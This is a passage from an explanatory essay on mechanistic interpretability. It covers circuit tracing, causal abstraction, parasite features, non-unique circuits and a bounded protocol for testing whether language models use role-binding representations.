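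The difference matters for systematicity. If the model has a separate feature for each pair of last digits, each feature is a common cause of many answers, including the year in a citation, but all additions have no common cause. Even if the model happens to have a feature for every pair, it could have had one for 6 plus 9 and lacked one for 7 plus 8. If the model uses a rotation instead, the same operation would handle every pair.

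The explanation is compositional, but its parts don't match the steps of the school procedure, which a classicist would expect to find. One part gives only an approximation, and the other corrects it, so the answer is exact. Behavior that follows exact rules therefore doesn't show that a network's parts are exact, and a researcher who looked only for digits and carries might wrongly conclude that the model had no method.

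### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does. One reason is that the substitute features do not fully reproduce the original activations. The graphs represent the difference with "error nodes", which influence the answer but have no interpretation.

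A more important gap for the systematicity debate is that the graphs copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe depend on where the model attends, so the most ambitious method for tracing circuits leaves much of the binding process unexplained.

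A small circuit could pass a test based on the model's top answer while leaving most of the model's computation unexplained. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model, of any given size, that best reproduces the model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to recover the most probable next words.

Connections between features are another obstacle. If features share dimensions, as superposition implies, two features can have a strong connection that plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connected features were never active together in millions of tokens of text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and argue that they make it hard to read a network like a computer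 program, even if every feature is clear. To study these weights, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to keep circuits from becoming tangled by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well. Some were small enough to draw and check completely. However, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. The results show that a transformer can be fully explained by its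 parts, but not that the models people actually use can be.

### Circuit tracing in late 2026

Attribution graphs spread quickly after 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, including Lindsey and Ameisen, have replicated and extended the method. Yet two of the largest teams no longer make complete explanations their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had made a similar change over the past year. The team's main project had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact.

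Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less, and investigators need to find out quickly why a model misbehaved. The team also wants to describe models at other levels of abstraction. The fullest test of explanation by parts may therefore have to wait, though none of this shows that the components aren't there.

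With some newer tools, researchers can look for intermediate results without tracing everything that leads to them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. For the question about Dallas, such a tool might reveal Texas, but it would not explain how the model got from Texas to Austin.

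Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is much more hopeful about reading networks directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most units that seem to have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata thinks a unit usually starts with one job and takes on related ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat a unit's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job and 2–4% remained unexplained.

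If this is right, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own units instead of through a substitute that introduces errors. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job, and treating "do it yourself" as an extension of "iy" is generous. Even with perfectly clear units, researchers would have to explain how attention selects Ann's drink rather than Joe's.

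## When an explanation by parts can be trusted

A tensor product fit, a dictionary of features and a circuit diagram all describe a network in terms of parts. Fodor suspected that Smolensky's trees were only labels that an analyst had attached to vectors, and the same could be true of these newer descriptions. Researchers therefore need a test that mere labels would fail, and they need to know how a wrong description could still pass it.

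### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction supplies such a test. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as systems of variables in which some variables determine others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm:

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

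where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the changes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task much like the animal test of sameness. A network receives two pairs of items, each coded as 0 or 1, and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first computes two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and then compares them.

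In a small hand-built network, the first layer has two units for each pair. For the first pair, the units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so they are equal exactly when the items match. Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the four units hold 1, 0, 0, 0. Only the second pair matches, so the network answers no. In a separate run on 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches. Copying the values of the first two units from that run into the earlier one changes the four units to 0, 0, 0, 0 and the answer to yes. Setting the algorithm's first variable to "match" also changes its answer to yes.

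This test is activation patching with a precise prediction. A label fails if changing what it names doesn't have the predicted effect. The test also fits Davies's demand that a rule describe what causes the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues connect it to what it means for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if someone sets the second variable to "no match" when both items are smiling faces, the algorithm misrepresents the faces and gives the wrong answer.

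In trained networks, the variables rarely have units of their own. When Geiger and others trained a network on the same task, they found no groups of units that matched the two variables, but they did find the variables after rotating the hidden state, which means describing it along new axes. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting the axes until swapping the values along some of them makes the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts.

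Networks seldom match a symbolic algorithm perfectly, which raises a problem for limitivists. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input. We can describe it as implementing the simple algorithm with an error, or as perfectly implementing a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. The second description fits the definition better, but Geiger and colleagues think the first may still explain more, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the odd answer. Causal abstraction measures how far a network departs from a symbolic algorithm, but treating those departures as errors requires a further argument.

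### How any algorithm can fit any network

The test also depends on which translations it allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from network to algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
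2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

They show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. They argue that the other assumptions are reasonable in practice.

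The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can carry unlimited information. The map turns the hidden state for the input 1, 0, 1, 1 into a vector in which every number, on its own, identifies the whole input. One of these numbers can stand for "first pair matches", since the whole input determines whether the pair matches. Replacing that number with the corresponding one for 0, 0, 1, 0 gives a mixture that no input would produce, so the map can translate it back into any unused hidden state. The proof uses one that makes the network answer yes, as the algorithm requires, and likewise matches every other mixture to an unused state that gives the required answer. There are always enough hidden states left because the real numbers are uncountable.

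The network therefore passes every test, even though the map performs all the computation that the algorithm describes. The same method would work for a rival algorithm with different variables.

Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such maps in practice, even for networks that break the fifth assumption. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the name order is ABAB or ABBA. With a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia language models. It also matched the two smallest models after training, though less well, even though those models never learned the task.

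This makes precise an old worry about constituents that a process can recover but that aren't physically present. If any recovery process counts, even an arbitrary number assigned to a sentence has constituents, because one can use the number to look up the sentence in a list. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar worry about computation in general, arguing that a sufficiently loose mapping would let almost any physical object implement almost any program. Many hoped that causal conditions would solve the problem, but the theorem shows that even matching the results of interventions is not enough if the map is unrestricted.

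A natural response is to allow only linear maps. These matched the largest Pythia model well only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers who adopt it may miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution to this dilemma, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear features.

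A better safeguard is to test the map on material that was not used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' complicated map failed on names that were not in its training data. Testing it on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so the test has to withhold the right material. McCoy and colleagues' test does this by withholding word-role pairs.

### When a simple map misleads

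Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, using the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is −1 for "the man next to the counter" and 1 for "the woman next to the counter", but it has no effect on later layers. The second is −0.5 for both, and later layers produce "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. The two hidden states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), and both lead to "is". Now suppose we edit the man's state along a new axis that runs diagonally between the two old ones. Moving it to the woman's position on that axis adds 1 to both numbers, which gives (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The verb changes because the edit raises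 the second number, so the result doesn't show that gender controls the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for gender and verbs in a Pythia model with a billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

They also found one that a researcher could easily take seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it carries a one as schoolchildren do. If so, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not find a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. It had combined a direction that separates problems with a carry from those without and a direction that shifts the answer by ten. Deleting both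 directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that Llama doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add, though it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

One could restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations, which never change a vector's length, can also find parasite features. They suggest looking at the geometry instead. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is plural, moving along the direction that separates the inputs should also change the output. In their two parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

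The danger is greatest when a method searches for edits that succeed, as distributed alignment search does. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues gave a related warning in 2024 about edits that work through a dormant pathway, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such edits aren't necessarily unfaithful to the model, and that the resulting explanations still help people predict and control it. That may be enough for an engineer. But an explanation of systematicity has to identify what produces the model's ordinary answers, and a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs can't produce them.

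Probes can also mislead, because a model may not use the information a probe reads, and a complicated probe may memorise a property instead of reading it from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. Yanai Elazar and colleagues later tested whether models rely on a property by removing it from their hidden states. Neither check is enough on its own, since a probe that passes the first may still read information the model doesn't use, and removing a property may disturb other information.

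### Several circuits in one small network

Even if every part of a circuit is real, another circuit may explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ.

One study first looked for circuits in a network and then tried to interpret them. It found 85 circuits, each a part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. A unit in such a circuit can often stand for more than one logical operation, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

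They then started from an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, for instance as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network, including perfect matches for both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable.

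The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

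These numbers exaggerate the problem for language models in one way. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Testing an explanation against a language model's behaviour on many kinds of sentence should rule out far more. But a larger model also has room for more alternative explanations, and nobody can search it exhaustively for them. Méloux and colleagues leave open how their results apply to large models.

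Not every explanation has to be unique, either. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion using different quantities and make the same predictions. A network could also contain two copies of one mechanism, and we would learn something from finding either. For the systematicity debate, it matters more whether competing circuits represent the constituents differently. If one circuit uses the same representation of John in both roles and another uses two unrelated ones, the two explanations make different predictions about words that appeared in only one role during training. Méloux and colleagues also note that a circuit's ability to work alone is weak evidence, and suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out.

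### A protocol with four verdicts

Every kind of evidence can mislead, so *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) combines several kinds and specifies in advance which conclusion each pattern of results allows. Its protocol, BOUNDED-RS, gives one of four verdicts on a proposed explanation.

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | Signs that the proposed representation exists are weak, unstable or unconnected to the behaviour. |
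| Present-only | Researchers can read the representation from hidden states, but have too little evidence that the model uses it. |
| Causal-use | Researchers can read the representation, edits to it work better than control edits, and the edits pass two validity checks. |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, contradictory or too close to call. |

Cao and Wang applied the protocol to T5, a family of language models with a separate encoder and decoder. They trained T5-small to turn sentences into logical forms such as

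help(agent=freya, theme=kira, agent_mod=brisk, theme_mod=careful)

where the agent is the one who helps, the theme is the one who receives help, and the last two entries are adjectives that describe them.

They generated 96 matched sets of seven sentences. Each set includes a simple active sentence and a target sentence with the same meaning, which is usually harder because it is passive or has a relative clause. The other five change the agent, change the theme, change both, swap their roles, or swap their adjectives. The model trained on 64 sets and was tested on the other 32. The training sentences included passives and relative clauses but never both in one sentence, and the model still got every held-out sentence right.

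The first explanation Cao and Wang tested was role-filler binding, with agent and theme as the roles. They checked whether they could read the bindings from the hidden states, then edited the role signal by transferring it between matched sentences, removing it, and copying it from an easy sentence into a hard one. They compared each edit with controls, such as a signal for the wrong role or a shuffled one. As validity checks, they tested whether the edited states resembled states the model produces naturally, and whether the effects appeared on the sentences where the explanation predicted them.

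One matched set shows how the scoring works. Transferring the role signal had an effect of 0.512, against 0.181 for the best control, which gives an advantage of 0.331. The protocol converts this into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − τ)/s))

Here x is the advantage, τ is a threshold of 0.245 and s is a scale of 0.05, so the score is about 0.85. An advantage exactly at the threshold would score 0.5. Removing the signal also had a larger effect than its control, as did copying the signal into the hard sentence. The edits passed both validity checks, and the set received the verdict "causal-use".

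Cao and Wang set the thresholds using models they had designed to have a known correct verdict. For example, they made "present-only" models by cutting the decoder's access to the encoder's information to a quarter. With these thresholds, binding received the verdict "causal-use" in all five T5-small models they trained from different starting points, and in three copies of the larger T5-base. On sentences from another benchmark, binding received the same verdict in two of three models and was undetermined in the third.

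The rival explanation was geometric: the model's success depends on relations spread across its hidden states and decoding steps, which need not be located in a vector for each role. Such explanations could take infinitely many forms, so Cao and Wang declared a search space of 36 candidates in three classes. None passed, and they judged the geometric explanation "unsupported" within that space.

This negative result is weaker than the positive one. Two of the three classes produced too few promising candidates to reach the causal test, and only the third had a control experiment showing that the search could find a real mechanism. The search also left out curved manifolds and circuits made of sparse features, both of which researchers have reported in language models, so Cao and Wang don't claim that T5 has no geometric mechanism.

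The clearest evidence for the protocol comes from 41 cases in which it was known whether the model used the representation. The model used it in 7 cases and did not in the other 34.

| Rule for concluding that the model uses a representation | False positives among 34 unused | Correct among 7 used |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read it | 13 | 7 |
| Edits to it change the output | 7 | 7 |
| The full protocol | 1 | 7 |

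The full protocol returned "undetermined" in 6 of the 41 cases, a modest drawback given that it avoided most of the false positives. Its least reliable verdict is "present-only". Among the other control models, it correctly returned that verdict for only one of two present-only cases for binding and one of three for geometry.

All the sentences were synthetic, and T5 is far smaller than current language models. The protocol tests only explanations that someone has proposed. "Causal-use" means that T5 uses information about who fills which role, but the tests don't show that its representations of Freya as agent and Freya as theme share a part that represents Freya. Showing that would still require leaving out some name-role pairs when estimating the signal.

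### Fits, dictionaries and circuits

McCoy and colleagues' tensor product fits largely avoid the objection about complicated maps, because the map is linear and usually predicts withheld pairs. Parasite features are also less of a worry, since the fits are optimized to reproduce the model's hidden states, not to make edits succeed. It is less clear that the fits are unique, because word-order roles did almost as well as task-specific ones in the language tasks. For arithmetic, where the test with withheld pairs was inconclusive, one can claim that the model uses the vectors but not that they have a common structure.

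Dictionary features are learned without labels, so researchers can't have fitted them to the algorithm they hoped to find. But another training run may divide the same activations differently, and a feature that is active on the right texts may play no part in the output. Editing the feature helps test whether it affects the output, but may not settle the question. Sutter and colleagues speculate in *Parasite Features* that an autoencoder could combine two unrelated directions into a single feature, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes outputs. Researchers should therefore also check that the model does worse without the feature and that the feature recurs in other training runs.

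A traced circuit gives stronger evidence that the model uses the parts, because researchers can edit an intermediate step and predict the new answer, as when they replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, some replacements needed unusually strong activations, and a check for natural states might reject them. Such edits also don't rule out a second route to the same answer, like the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Feng and Steinhardt's binding labels pass a harder test, because swapping the labels on both names and countries undid the effect of swapping either alone. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would be unlikely to do that.
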